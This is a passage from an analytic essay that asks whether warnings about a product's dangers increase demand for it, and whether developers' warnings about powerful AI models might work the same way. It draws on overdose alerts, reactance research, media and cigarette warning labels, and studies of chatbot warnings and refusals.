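| Would take the usual dose or more | 7.9% | 10.3% |

Both groups knew that the pills might be strong, so the difference between them shows what the alert added to that knowledge. The alert reduced demand and more than doubled the share who would refuse the pills, with no detectable rise in people planning a normal or larger dose. This is close to the comparison that critics of AI warnings need, between a warning and a plain claim that the product is powerful.

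The experiment could not detect people who look for a batch, however, because every participant imagined already owning the pills. It also measured only what participants intended to do. Keygan and colleagues note that intentions to use MDMA have predicted later use in other research, but a person at a festival with friends may not do what they said in a survey. The alert group could choose the answer "no, because I saw the alert", which may have nudged some people towards the cautious reply. The typical participant was 22, and the results may not apply to someone who has injected heroin for 20 years and will be ill without it.

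The researchers also tried 18 versions of the alert, varying what it said about the dose, the effects and what to do. None of these changes clearly affected whether people would refuse the pills or take fewer.

### Why some people want the dangerous batch

Long-term opioid users develop tolerance and need more of the drug to get the same effect. Some of the Floridians who preferred fentanyl said they would now need so much heroin that buying it made no financial sense. Fentanyl was also cheaper and easier to find, and one man said he needed only a little. In Vancouver, Kerr and colleagues found that poverty and the high price and shifting quality of heroin made the coroners' advice harder to follow.

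A strong batch is even more attractive when the usual supply is weak. If heroin is normally 20% pure, a gram contains 0.2 grams of the drug, while a gram from the 2011 batch contained 0.5. At the same price per gram, a buyer would get two and a half times as much of the drug for the same money. An alert about such a batch resembles a notice that a shop has more than halved its prices, but buyers who don't account for the higher purity before injecting risk an overdose.

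Withdrawal pushes people the same way. A woman in the Florida study said she would use heroin whatever else was in it, because throwing it away would leave her "dope sick". Someone facing withdrawal can believe an alert and still not act on it.

Many users also think they can manage the dose. Mars, Ondocsin and Ciccarone (2018), in *Toots, tastes and tester shots*, interviewed 91 heroin injectors in Baltimore, Chicago, San Francisco, Massachusetts and New Hampshire, who described many ways of judging the drug's strength. Some snorted or smoked a little first. Others injected part of the dose and waited, or watched a friend with a higher tolerance go first. These methods make sense, but only a minority of the people interviewed used them. Several of the Floridians who wanted to avoid fentanyl relied on its colour and smell, which doesn't work because it has no smell and comes in several colours.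 People can therefore seek out a dangerous batch because they overestimate their skill, and Kerr and colleagues list perceived invincibility among the reasons the Vancouver warning had little effect.

To some users, the stronger drug even seemed safer. One man in Florida said that nobody knows what is in heroin, but "with fentanyl, at least I know what I'm taking so I don't die". By his reasoning, an alert that identifies a batch makes that batch more predictable than a mixture that might contain anything.

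Dealers also use a drug's reputation to sell it, and a warning can serve as the sales pitch. In *I don’t want to die* (2023), a person who injected drugs recalled that dealers would hand out samples of fentanyl and say, "Be careful, it is strong". The people who kept injecting got used to the drug and eventually felt cheated by a bag that didn't contain it. Kerr and colleagues also mention dealers' sales tactics in Vancouver. An official alert could make a dealer's claim of strength believable, just as a developer's warning raises a buyer's estimate of a model. Since heroin carries no reliable label, a dealer can claim that any bag comes from the batch in the news.

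Users and officials may also understand the word "strong" differently. Volpe, Brien and colleagues (2023) designed alerts with 31 health workers in the Australian state of Victoria. In *We don't live in a harm reduction world*, they point out that people can read news of high strength as a statement about quality when it was meant as a warning about risk. Both readings are correct, so correcting misunderstandings would not remove the alert's attraction.

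### What the interviews cannot show

None of the studies compares overdoses or drug sales in a town that had an alert with those in a similar town that had none. The interviewers mostly met people at needle exchanges, through health programmes or by word of mouth, and relied on what those people remembered and were willing to admit. Kerr and colleagues spoke only to people who were still injecting heroin, so their study could not include anyone the warning had frightened into stopping or anyone who had found the batch and died.

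Knowing that a minority seeks the batch also isn't enough to tell whether an alert does more harm than good. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people in a town inject heroin and that without an alert 200 of them would buy from a strong batch by chance. If a usual dose from it carries a 2% risk of death, about four would die. Now suppose the town issues an alert and 150 people seek out the batch and find it. Of the other 850, 170 would have bought it by chance, but half of those recognise it and refuse, so 85 take it. In all, 235 people take heroin from the batch instead of 200, so the alert has had a promotional effect.

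If all 235 inject their usual dose, the expected number of deaths rises to 4.7. If knowing about the batch leads them to take less and the risk falls to 1%, the expected number is about 2.4, and the alert has saved lives while increasing demand. Fielden and Marsh argue that even people who try to find a strong drug may take precautions with it. Almost nobody interviewed in Vancouver or Geelong reported being more careful, which gives that argument little support. The larger set of Australian interviews is more encouraging, because people who took extra precautions outnumbered those who sought the drug by more than two to one.

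### When an alert attracts, and whether AI buyers are in that position

The studies suggest that several conditions make an alert attractive. No researcher has tested them separately, and the interviewees who looked for the batch usually met several at once. The table compares these conditions with the situation of a company considering an AI model after a warning about dangerous capabilities.

| Condition | Drug users who sought the batch | Companies that buy AI models |
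|---|---|---|
| The danger comes from a quality that buyers want | Yes, strength | Often, as with hacking skill; rarely when the warning is about a model that misbehaves |
| They already use this kind of product | Yes | Many do |
| What they have now is too weak for them | Yes, because of tolerance or a poor supply | Sometimes, mainly for the hardest work |
| They believe they can control the danger | Often, and often wrongly | Usually |
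| They know which product it is and can get it | Uncertain | They know which it is, but a withheld model may be out of reach |
| Someone sells the product on its reputation for danger | Dealers | Possibly the developer that issued the warning |

The most important condition is that the alert describes something buyers want, because otherwise they have no reason to look for the batch. In 2005, according to Fielden and Marsh, someone in Vancouver sold stolen methadone powder as heroin, and ten people died within two weeks. An alert that a bag contains the wrong drug gives a heroin buyer little reason to look for it, much as a warning that a model ignores its instructions gives a company little reason to buy it.

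Heroin users risk their own lives, whereas AI buyers can expect much of the harm to fall on strangers. This weakens one strong reason for caution, so a larger share of AI buyers might respond to a warning by buying.

Other differences could make companies less likely than drug users to seek out a product after a warning. A company does not fall ill if it goes without a new model for six months, so it can wait for independent tests. A manager who buys something that its own maker has called dangerous may also have to explain the decision to lawyers, insurers or a regulator. The heroin interviews mostly concern people with an urgent need and little money. The Australian finding that fewer than one in ten people sought a drug after an alert therefore cannot be used to estimate how many companies would seek a model.

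The source of the warning matters too. A developer that warns about its own model is more like a dealer who says the drug is strong than like a coroner. The nearest equivalent to an overdose alert in AI is a report from a government tester, such as the AI Security Institute's results on Mythos Preview.

The product is easier to find in AI because an announcement names the model and its maker, whereas people who heard the 2011 warning had to guess the district. Getting the product can be harder. A heroin user can ask another dealer, but a company that Anthropic has not selected can only ask Anthropic, as the Indian payments firms did, or buy a weaker model from someone else. A rival that claims to match the withheld model also faces more scrutiny than a dealer with a mislabelled bag, because buyers can try the model on their own code before paying much for it.

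Criminals who already use AI to break into computers are probably the AI audience most like the seekers in Vancouver. They want the skill the warning describes, and weaker models may no longer be enough for them. Unlike drug users, they expect other people to suffer the harm, and the main danger to themselves is arrest. A developer can keep most of them from getting a model by withholding it, whereas nobody can withhold a batch of heroin that is already on the street. But they can still learn that such a model is possible and watch for a developer that will sell them something similar.

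## Psychological reactance and the appeal of restricted things

A heroin user who seeks out a strong batch wants its strength, and a bank that asks for Mythos wants its ability to find software flaws. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people can also want something simply because someone is trying to take it away. He called the urge to regain a threatened or lost freedom psychological reactance. If AI customers feel it, restricting a model could make it more attractive even to people who have learned nothing new about what it can do.

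### Brehm's theory

Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, divide reactance theory into four steps. First, a person believes they are free to do something, which requires knowing about the option and feeling able to take it. Second, something threatens or eliminates that freedom. An order or pushy advice is a threat, because the person can still ignore it, whereas an outright ban eliminates the option. Third, the person experiences reactance, mainly as anger and objections to the message. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom.

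The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage American college students, who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also encourage others to do the forbidden thing, or become hostile toward whoever forbade it. They may come to want it more.

Brehm and three colleagues tested this last effect in an experiment published in 1966. Students listened to four records and rated them, expecting to choose one to keep at a later session. When they returned, the experimenters told some of them that the record they had ranked third had not arrived. On average, these students rated the missing record more highly than before. Ratings did not rise among students who had never been promised a choice, which fits the theory, since they had no freedom to lose. Nobody had warned the students about the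 record or praised it, so its new appeal can't have come from anything they had learned about the music.

Reactance grows with the severity of the threat and with how obviously someone is trying to persuade. Brehm also expected it to be stronger when nothing else could meet the same need, though few researchers have tested this. However, *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) describes a curve on which reactance is weak both when a restriction is easy to get around and when getting around it is impossible. This would explain why some studies find more reactance just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards.

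Psychologists still disagree about why a forbidden option gains appeal. Schumpe and Leander suggest that people judge how well an action serves one goal partly by how much it damages another, so ice cream seems more enjoyable the worse it seems for a diet. In a pilot study, stressing the harm of a behaviour made weakly committed people less willing to engage in it and strongly committed people more willing. If that pattern is general, a warning might discourage casual users of a product while attracting its enthusiasts.

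### How researchers measure it

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. Early researchers therefore inferred it from what people wanted or did after a threat to their freedom, which left room for other explanations such as curiosity.

Since 2005, most communication researchers have measured reactance with a method developed by James Dillard and Lijiang Shen. Participants read a message, rate their anger on four items, and report the thoughts it prompted. The researchers count the hostile thoughts, or ask participants to rate their own thoughts, and treat anger and hostile thoughts together as reactance. They often also ask participants whether the message seemed to threaten their freedom. Other teams have built a 10-item scale for situations without a persuasive message and a three-item scale for health warnings, and some have recorded changes in heart rate.

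These tools measure a passing state, while others measure how easily a person becomes reactant in general. The best known of these is a 14-item questionnaire with statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". Some researchers doubt that it captures a stable trait, because its scores don't consistently predict how people respond to provocative messages.

### Do warning labels make films more attractive?

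The record experiment removed an option, but a warning label usually leaves the choice with the viewer. Researchers who study media labels have two opposing hypotheses about the effect. Under the forbidden fruit hypothesis, viewers treat a label as an attempt to control them and want the film more, while under the tainted fruit hypothesis, they believe the label and want the film less.

Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises three experiments with American students that the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published in 1996. In the first, warnings increased interest in violent programmes, especially when they came from the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesperson on public health. In the second, labelled programmes appealed most to students who scored high on a reactance questionnaire. In the third, the label "this film contains some violence" attracted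 less interest than one that added "viewer discretion is advised". Both labels disclosed the violence, so the extra interest probably came from the advice.

Bushman then tried the same comparison with food in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (1998). He had 360 students rate how much they wanted to taste three cream cheeses and then choose one to eat. A third saw a label giving the share of calories from fat, a third saw the same label with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and the rest saw no label. Compared with students who saw no label, those who saw only the fat information wanted the full-fat cheese less, and those who also saw the warning wanted it about as much.

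Bushman concluded that the warning had made students want the fatty cheese more. But the warning raised desire only relative to the informative label, and that difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Compared with no label, the warning had no detectable effect on desire, so at most it failed to reduce it. When the students chose what to eat, both labels moved them towards the lower-fat cheeses by similar amounts, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ). The difference between men and women was about three times as large.

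In 2003 Bushman and Joanne Cantor combined the label studies published up to then. They found that labels reduced the appeal of films and programmes for children under 8 and increased it for people aged 8 to about 22. The average effect was 0.25 for males and 0.003 for females. Bushman's largest experiment followed in 2006, with 900 people aged 9 to 77. Warnings again attracted more interest than informative labels or no labels.

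These experiments used unrealistic materials. Participants usually saw only a short description of an invented film, with the warning in capital letters between asterisks. In *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) used the full covers of real but little-known DVDs and video games, with the ordinary Dutch age and content symbols at their normal size. The table shows their result beside those of the nine earlier experiments they reviewed.

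| Year | Participants | What they knew about the product | Did labels increase its appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 65 Americans aged 15–18 | 175-word summaries of invented films | No |
| 1992 | 65 college students in Britain | Titles of nine rock albums | Yes |
| 1992 | 145 Americans aged 11–15 | Real album covers | No, they reduced it |
| 1996 | 360 American students | One-paragraph descriptions of invented films | Yes |
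| 1997 | 297 Americans aged 5–14 | One-sentence television listings | Only for boys |
| 1998 | 374 Americans aged 5–15 | One-sentence television listings | Under one rating system only |
| 1998 | 105 Americans, average age 22 | One-paragraph film descriptions | Yes |
| 2006 | 900 Americans aged 9–77 | One-paragraph descriptions of invented films | Yes |
| 2008 | 310 Dutch children aged 7–17 | One-paragraph descriptions of video games | Yes |
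| 2012 | 657 Dutch pupils aged 9–11 and 13–15 | Full covers of real DVDs and games | No |

The Dutch pupils rated each cover out of 10. Their average rating was 6.00 for covers with no age symbol, 6.02 when the symbol showed that they were old enough and 6.01 when it showed that they were too young. Content warnings for violence, sex and bad language lowered the ratings of the 9- to 11-year-olds from 6.45 to 6.12 and had no clear effect on the older group. Gosselt and colleagues also found no effect among the 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking.

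Their explanation is that a label matters most to people who know little else about the product. In the first of the 1992 studies, researchers gave students a list of album titles and told them that one album was the only one declared legally obscene in Great Britain. The students ranked that album higher than a comparison group did, but it was also the only album they had been told anything about. The 1980 study doesn't fit this explanation, because its labels had no effect even though its summaries were short. The Dutch pupils may also have paid little attention to the small symbols, although the younger ones noticed them enough to be put off.

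Even where labels attract people, reactance may not be the reason, because fans of violent games also learn from a violence label what a game contains. Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?*, tried to separate the two explanations by having 20 minors and 21 adults choose repeatedly between pairs of game covers. An 18+ label gives both groups the same information but restricts only the minors. The minors preferred covers with labels and the adults did not, which favours reactance over information. However, a violence label attracted the minors about as much as the 18+ label, although it forbade nothing. The study was also very small, and its reactance questionnaire was too unreliable to use.

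Real audiences have been less inclined to seek out what they are warned about. Hamilton (1994), in *Marketing Violence*, analysed the ratings of 2,295 films that American networks showed in prime time between 1987 and 1993. After allowing for other influences on audience size, he found that fewer children aged 2 to 11 watched the 44 films that carried an advisory. Parents were probably responsible, so the result is weak evidence of what the children wanted. But it shows that a warning can reduce a product's audience by reaching someone other than the user.

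### What the meta-analyses found

Most reactance research since 2005 has been about the wording of messages. Experimenters give one group a forceful message ("you must stop") and another a gentler one ("consider stopping"), then measure anger, hostile thoughts and agreement. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such experiments.

Li and Shi (2025) combined 33 studies in *Message effects on psychological reactance* and found that forceful language increased reactance, with a correlation (r) of about .20. The correlation was .21 for anger and .17 for hostile thoughts. With two equal groups, r = .20 means that the average reader of the forceful message would feel more reactance than about 66% of those who read the gentler one. There was no detectable difference between messages that stressed the benefits of acting and those that stressed the drawbacks of not acting.

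Reactance was also associated with weaker persuasion. Li and Shi put the correlation at −.23 for anger and −.18 for hostile thoughts. If forceful wording affected persuasion only by making people angry, its overall effect would be small, about −.05. That is the product of two modest correlations, .21 between forceful wording and anger and −.23 between anger and persuasion. If half of all readers followed the advice, an effect of that size would correspond to about 52 or 53 in 100 following it after the gentle message and 47 or 48 after the forceful one.

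Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 health studies covering 10,658 participants and found the same sequence. Forceful language made people feel that their freedom was under threat, this feeling was associated with reactance, and reactance was associated with less persuasion. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak, and that results varied widely between experiments. Adding more forceful features to a message did not reliably make the reaction stronger. The two meta-analyses cover much the same field and probably share some experiments, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

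Petrova warns that bossy health messages could produce a boomerang effect, but a less persuasive message has not necessarily backfired. Suppose that 50 people in 100 would use a risky product with no warning, 40 after a gentle warning and 44 after a forceful one. The forceful warning persuaded fewer people than the gentle one, but it still cut use by 6 people in 100. An experiment that compared only the two warnings would measure the gap between 40 and 44, but without the no-warning figure of 50, it could not show whether the forceful warning had reduced use or increased it.

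In a 1991 experiment, college students drank more after high-threat messages about alcohol than after low-threat ones. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a boomerang, but the comparison shows only that the high-threat messages did worse, not that they made students drink more than they would have with no message.

### What reactance predicts for AI users

People feel reactance when they think a freedom they have is under threat, so a warning that forbids nothing should arouse little of it. Few readers would take the AI Security Institute's advice to install updates and control access as an attack on their freedom to use AI. A call for a pause in AI development, like the one Jacob Coxon made when he left Anthropic, is more likely to provoke people who rely on new models, because they could lose something if governments agreed.

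A withheld model resembles the missing record only for customers who expected to be able to buy it. Many of Anthropic's customers probably did, since the company had sold its earlier models to the general public. Close substitutes should weaken the reaction. A programmer who can use a nearly equivalent model from OpenAI has less reason to feel deprived than a security team that believes only Mythos can find certain flaws.

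Filters, which make a model refuse certain requests, affect users more personally, because the refusal interrupts a task and usually comes minutes after the same model answered other requests. A government ban takes away a tool people already use, so it should provoke the most reactance, perhaps especially in the days before it takes effect. If people can't evade the ban, they may eventually stop minding it.

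These predictions concern individuals. The participants in the label and wording experiments were mostly students, schoolchildren and members of the public deciding for themselves. A company that buys a model has to justify the cost to people who may not be angry about a restriction. Reactance could still matter if an irritated engineer or executive makes the request, but the existing experiments don't show how often that happens.

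### Tests with AI users

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a plain warning. The 2,610 participants described a real conflict in their lives to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

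Both explicit warnings made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. The plain AI notice had no detectable effect, and no banner made people more likely to say they would return. The warnings also lowered trust in the chatbot, although they did not reliably reduce its influence on how people judged their own conflict.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, warning banners did not make people want the chatbot more. This is evidence against a boomerang effect from warnings that forbid nothing, but the banners described a fault in the chatbot's behaviour, not a skill that a buyer might want. The researchers did not measure anger or perceived threats to freedom, so the experiment does not show whether anyone felt reactance.

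Other researchers have measured chatbot users' reactance to the chatbot's manner. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) reports that polite feedback caused less anger and a weaker sense of threatened freedom, but some users found it unsurprising and dull. Blunt feedback struck some people as curt and upset them. The study suggests that people can react to software much as they react to a pushy person, which would have to be true for filters to provoke reactance.

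Refusals annoy people. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 responses to requests for which they had been assigned an innocent or a harmful motive. Compared with a full answer, every kind of refusal lowered satisfaction and willingness to use the model again, and flat refusals lowered them most. Giving general information without the useful details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The frustration fits the anger step of Brehm's theory, but the researchers did not ask whether people wanted the refused information more afterwards. Refusals also made people less willing to return to the model, which is the opposite of promoting it, though some users could move to a rival with looser filters.

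Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italians quickly increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that searches for "VPN", a service that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level when it ended.

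Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, which gave users no evidence that the model was powerful, so the rush to evade the block can't be explained by a warning that advertised ChatGPT's abilities. The rush doesn't establish reactance either. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italian programmers affiliated with organisations were about half as likely to publish new software in the first two working days of the ban, so many people may have just wanted their work tool back. To show reactance, researchers would have to find that Italians wanted ChatGPT more than they had before the ban, and searches for ways round a block don't measure that.

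No published experiment appears to have tested whether withholding an AI model makes people want it more through reactance. A direct test would use four descriptions of the same model, with or without a warning about its hacking skills, and either on sale or withheld for an unrelated reason such as a licensing dispute. Participants would report their anger, their sense of lost freedom and the price they would pay. If withholding the model raised both anger and the price even without a warning, that would point to reactance. If the price rose only with the warning, whether or not the model was on sale, buyers would be responding to what they had learned about its abilities.

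## Warning labels on cigarettes and medicines

In 1966, the United States became the first country to require warnings on cigarette packs. Smokers see the labels many times a day and often resent them, so if irritating warnings commonly encouraged smoking, the effect should be easy to find there. In most trials, though, the labels helped a little or made no difference. The best-known experiments in which a health warning raised sales used advertisements instead of packs, and sales rose only when people made the purchase weeks or months after seeing the warning.

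### Pictures compared with words

By 2015, 77 countries and jurisdictions required cigarette packs to carry pictures of the harm smoking does. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments that compared such pictures with text alone. The experiments covered 33,613 people in 16 countries. Pictures did better on 20 of 25 measures. They held people's attention longer, caused more fear and disgust, and made people think harder about the warning. They also raised intentions to quit by 0.54 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a picture had a stronger intention to quit than about 70% of those who saw only text.

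Pictures and text did equally well on four of the other five measures, including how likely people thought smoking was to harm them. Pictures did worse on the fifth, causing half a standard deviation more reactance. The pictures therefore made people both angrier and more inclined to quit. A researcher who had measured only the anger might have predicted a boomerang effect.

These experiments provide little evidence about smoking itself. In most of them, people saw each warning once, often on a computer screen, and answered questions immediately. Only one of the 37 studies measured whether anyone smoked less. It followed 56 smokers for four weeks and found no change, but a study that small could easily have missed a modest effect. The gap between picture and text warnings also depended on the study design. When the same people rated both kinds of label, they rated pictures 1.37 standard deviations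 higher than text on how much the label would motivate people to avoid smoking. When separate groups each saw one kind, as smokers in any one country do, the gap was 0.51.

### Labels on smokers' own packs

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, tested warning labels on smokers' own cigarette packs. For four weeks, 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina brought roughly a week's supply of cigarettes to regular appointments, where staff stuck labels on the packs. Half the smokers, chosen at random, got a picture with text across the top half of the front and back, and the rest got one of the existing text warnings on the side.

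During the trial, 40% of smokers given picture warnings tried to quit, compared with 34% of those given text warnings. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, or about 20 people, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly four points.

Pictures did not make smokers think harm was more likely, and the picture and text groups both rated the likelihood at 3.4 out of 5. According to the review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a later analysis found that the pictures had changed almost no beliefs or attitudes. They did increase fear, disgust and anger, and smokers with pictures had 1.8 conversations about the warning in the final week, against 1.2 in the text group. The labels seem to have worked by reminding smokers of a danger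 they already knew about, rather than by teaching them anything new.

The trial relied on smokers' own reports of their attempts to quit, and some may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The volunteers may also have been unusually interested in quitting. The picture labels were larger and more prominent than the text labels, which may explain part of their effect.

A longer trial in San Diego, known as CASA, recruited only daily smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months, 357 of them bought their usual cigarettes from the researchers through a website (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*). One group received ordinary American packs, a second received olive packs with no branding, and a third received packs with Australian warning pictures of a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby and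 throat cancer.

The pictures made smokers think more often about quitting and enjoy their cigarettes less, but all three groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day. Saliva tests for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference between the groups. After three months, 5.5% of the picture group had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packs.

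CASA contradicts the earlier trial less than it seems to. Only 16 participants quit for 30 days, so its result is compatible with anything from pictures cutting the odds of quitting by two-thirds to tripling them. Brewer and colleagues' estimate, that pictures raised the odds of having quit for a week by about half, is well inside that range. Smokers in CASA also got roughly half their cigarettes outside the study, and the researchers texted every group twice a day with questions about smoking. The texts may have prompted even those with ordinary packs to cut down.

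The CASA labels made smokers more likely to hide their packs. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (Pierce, Kealey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share who hid their pack at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57% among smokers with picture packs and hardly changed among those with ordinary packs. The extra hiding stopped when the smokers went back to ordinary packs. Nearly a third of those who answered a closing questionnaire about the picture packs described bad reactions from family, friends or others nearby. A branded pack on a café table advertises cigarettes to everyone who sees it, so a label that makes smokers hide the pack reduces that advertising even if they keep smoking. A year after the study began, 78% of the picture group and 76% of the ordinary-pack group were smoking daily, a difference that chance could easily produce.

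### Smokers who resent the labels

If reactance stopped warnings from working, the smokers most angered by them should be the least likely to quit. *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?* (Cho, Thrasher and colleagues, 2016) followed 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States. The smokers looked at their own country's labels, rated their anger, annoyance and irritation on a seven-point scale, and reported four months later whether they had tried to quit.

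More irritated smokers were slightly more likely to have tried to quit. Each extra point on the scale went with 4% higher odds of an attempt, or 3% after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and earlier attempts. The 4% figure would correspond to a rise from roughly 42% attempting to quit at the bottom of the scale to 48% at the top. When Cho and colleagues also adjusted for whether smokers avoided the labels or had put off a cigarette because of them, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

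Smokers who tried not to see the labels were also more likely to attempt to quit (59%, against 36% of the rest). Cho and colleagues suggest that both irritation and avoidance may be signs of worry about smoking.

The study did not randomly assign smokers to be made angry, so it cannot show that anger caused anyone to quit. Smokers who were already worried may have been both more irritable and more likely to try quitting. The study does show that a hostile reaction to a warning is a poor predictor of what people do next. Petrova found a weak link between reactance and persuasion in studies of health messages, which supports the same conclusion.

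### Weak effects or a boomerang?

The trials on smokers' own packs compared a new label with packs that still carried a text warning, so they cannot show whether text alone deters anyone. *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) included a group that saw no warning. For three weeks, 1,029 American adults who smoked little cigars or cigarillos answered daily online surveys. One group saw mock packs with graphic warnings, another saw packs with the existing text warnings, and a third saw no packs.

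At the end, intentions to quit averaged 2.9 on a four-point scale in the graphic group, 2.5 in the text group and 2.6 in the group that saw no packs. The text group also put off slightly fewer cigars than the group that saw no packs, but both differences were small enough to be chance, so the text warnings failed but did not backfire. About 40% of the graphic group had tried to quit in the past week, compared with about 30% of each of the other groups. However, the graphic group had started with more attempts, and its increase was not reliably larger than that of the group that saw no packs.

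Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, had 100 young waterpipe smokers in Florida smoke in two 45-minute sessions, one with a pictorial warning on the device and one without. The smokers' exposure to toxic substances was lower with the warning.

Text warnings can work when the danger is less familiar. *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*, a news release from the American cancer centre UNC Lineberger, describes a meta-analysis of text-only warnings with 22,549 participants. Many people who vape may still learn something from a sentence about harmful chemicals, whereas smokers have read "smoking kills" for decades. That explanation is plausible, but the analysis did not test it. The analysis also measured beliefs and intentions, not how many people stopped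 vaping.

Studies of whole populations also find more quitting. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions to tackle smoking* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 476 studies of tobacco policies. Health warnings raised the odds of quitting by 79%, more than tax increases did. If 5 smokers in 100 would have quit anyway, between 8 and 9 would quit with warnings. Yet only smoking bans, anti-smoking campaigns and tax increases clearly reduced the share of people who smoke. Three-quarters of the studies were observational, and governments often introduce labels together with other measures, which makes the effect of labels hard to isolate. Strong and colleagues cite one analysis that linked Canada's graphic labels to less smoking and another, covering 60 countries, that found no such link.

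None of this evidence suggests that labels make people smoke more. But cigarette labels describe only harm, while overdose alerts and warnings about a model's hacking skills also describe something the user wants. No one learns from a picture of a gangrenous foot that the cigarette is strong or well made. Cigarette trials are therefore good evidence that warnings about pure drawbacks rarely backfire, but they provide very little evidence about warnings that also describe something appealing.

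### A warning that raised orders three months ahead

Warnings in advertisements appear beside the seller's praise, unlike those in the trials above, which came on the product. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) reports four experiments on such advertisements in Israel.

In the first, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar cigarette brand, with or without a warning about the risks of smoking. The researchers then offered them packs at $2.00 each. Half the smokers expected delivery within a day and half expected it in three months. The warning cut the average order from 3.00 packs to 0.75 among those expecting delivery within a day, but raised it from 0.87 to 5.16 among those expecting it in three months. The smokers thought they were placing real orders, though nobody received any cigarettes.

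The second experiment offered 74 women packages of an artificial sweetener, either right after they saw an advertisement for it or two weeks later. In the fourth, 76 men rated a hair-loss medicine that could cause weight gain, again either right away or two weeks later. The table gives the averages. In both experiments, the warning lowered interest at first and raised it after the delay.

| Product | Measure | At once, no warning | At once, warning | Delayed, no warning | Delayed, warning |
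|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Packs ordered | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener | Packages ordered | 5.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Hair-loss medicine | Appeal out of 7 | 4.29 | 3.17 | 3.35 | 4.94 |

In the third experiment, 34 men saw an advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction medicine and a warning about heart disease. Men who believed the drug would launch in a year found it more attractive, worried less about side effects and trusted the advertisement more than men who expected it soon. Because every man saw the warning, this experiment cannot show that the warning itself made the drug more attractive.

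### Why trust might outlast worry

Steinhart and colleagues explain the pattern with construal-level theory, according to which people think about near events in concrete detail and about distant ones in terms of their gist. An advertisement with a warning can earn trust that plain praise does not, because it presents both good and bad points. The side effect is a detail, while the impression that the advertiser has been honest is closer to the gist. The further off the purchase is, or the longer ago the buyer saw the advertisement, the less the buyer thinks about the side effect and the more about the honesty.

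This explanation requires a buyer's worry about a side effect to fade faster than the trust gained from the warning. Suppose, as an invented example, that an advertisement promises a benefit worth 100 to a buyer, who thinks the promise has a 40% chance of being true. The product is worth 40 to that buyer. A warning makes the seller seem more honest and raises the buyer's estimate to 55%, but worry about the side effect subtracts 25. The product is now worth 30, so the warning has reduced demand. Three months later, the trust has lasted but the worry subtracts only 5. The product is worth 50, more than it would have been without the warning.

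A warning backfires this way only if trust fades more slowly than worry. If both shrink to a fifth of their original size, the extra trust adds 3, the worry takes away 5, and the warning still reduces demand slightly. Brewer and colleagues mention studies in which the effects of cigarette labels partly wore out over time.

Some data fit the idea that trust lasts longer. Two weeks after seeing the hair-loss advertisement, men who had seen it with a warning rated its trustworthiness 4.88 out of 7, against 3.35 for men who had seen it without one. The researchers also asked 100 women what they remembered of the sweetener advertisement. General recollections, such as "I saw a warning", made up about 21% of the total soon after viewing and 63% days later.

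Other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the warning works by earning trust. Men who rated the hair-loss advertisement immediately trusted it no more with the warning (3.56) than without it (3.65), so the warning did not measurably increase trust until later. In pilot studies, most participants did not believe that a seller had issued the warning voluntarily. A warning required by law is little evidence of the seller's honesty, so it is less clear why it should have earned any trust.

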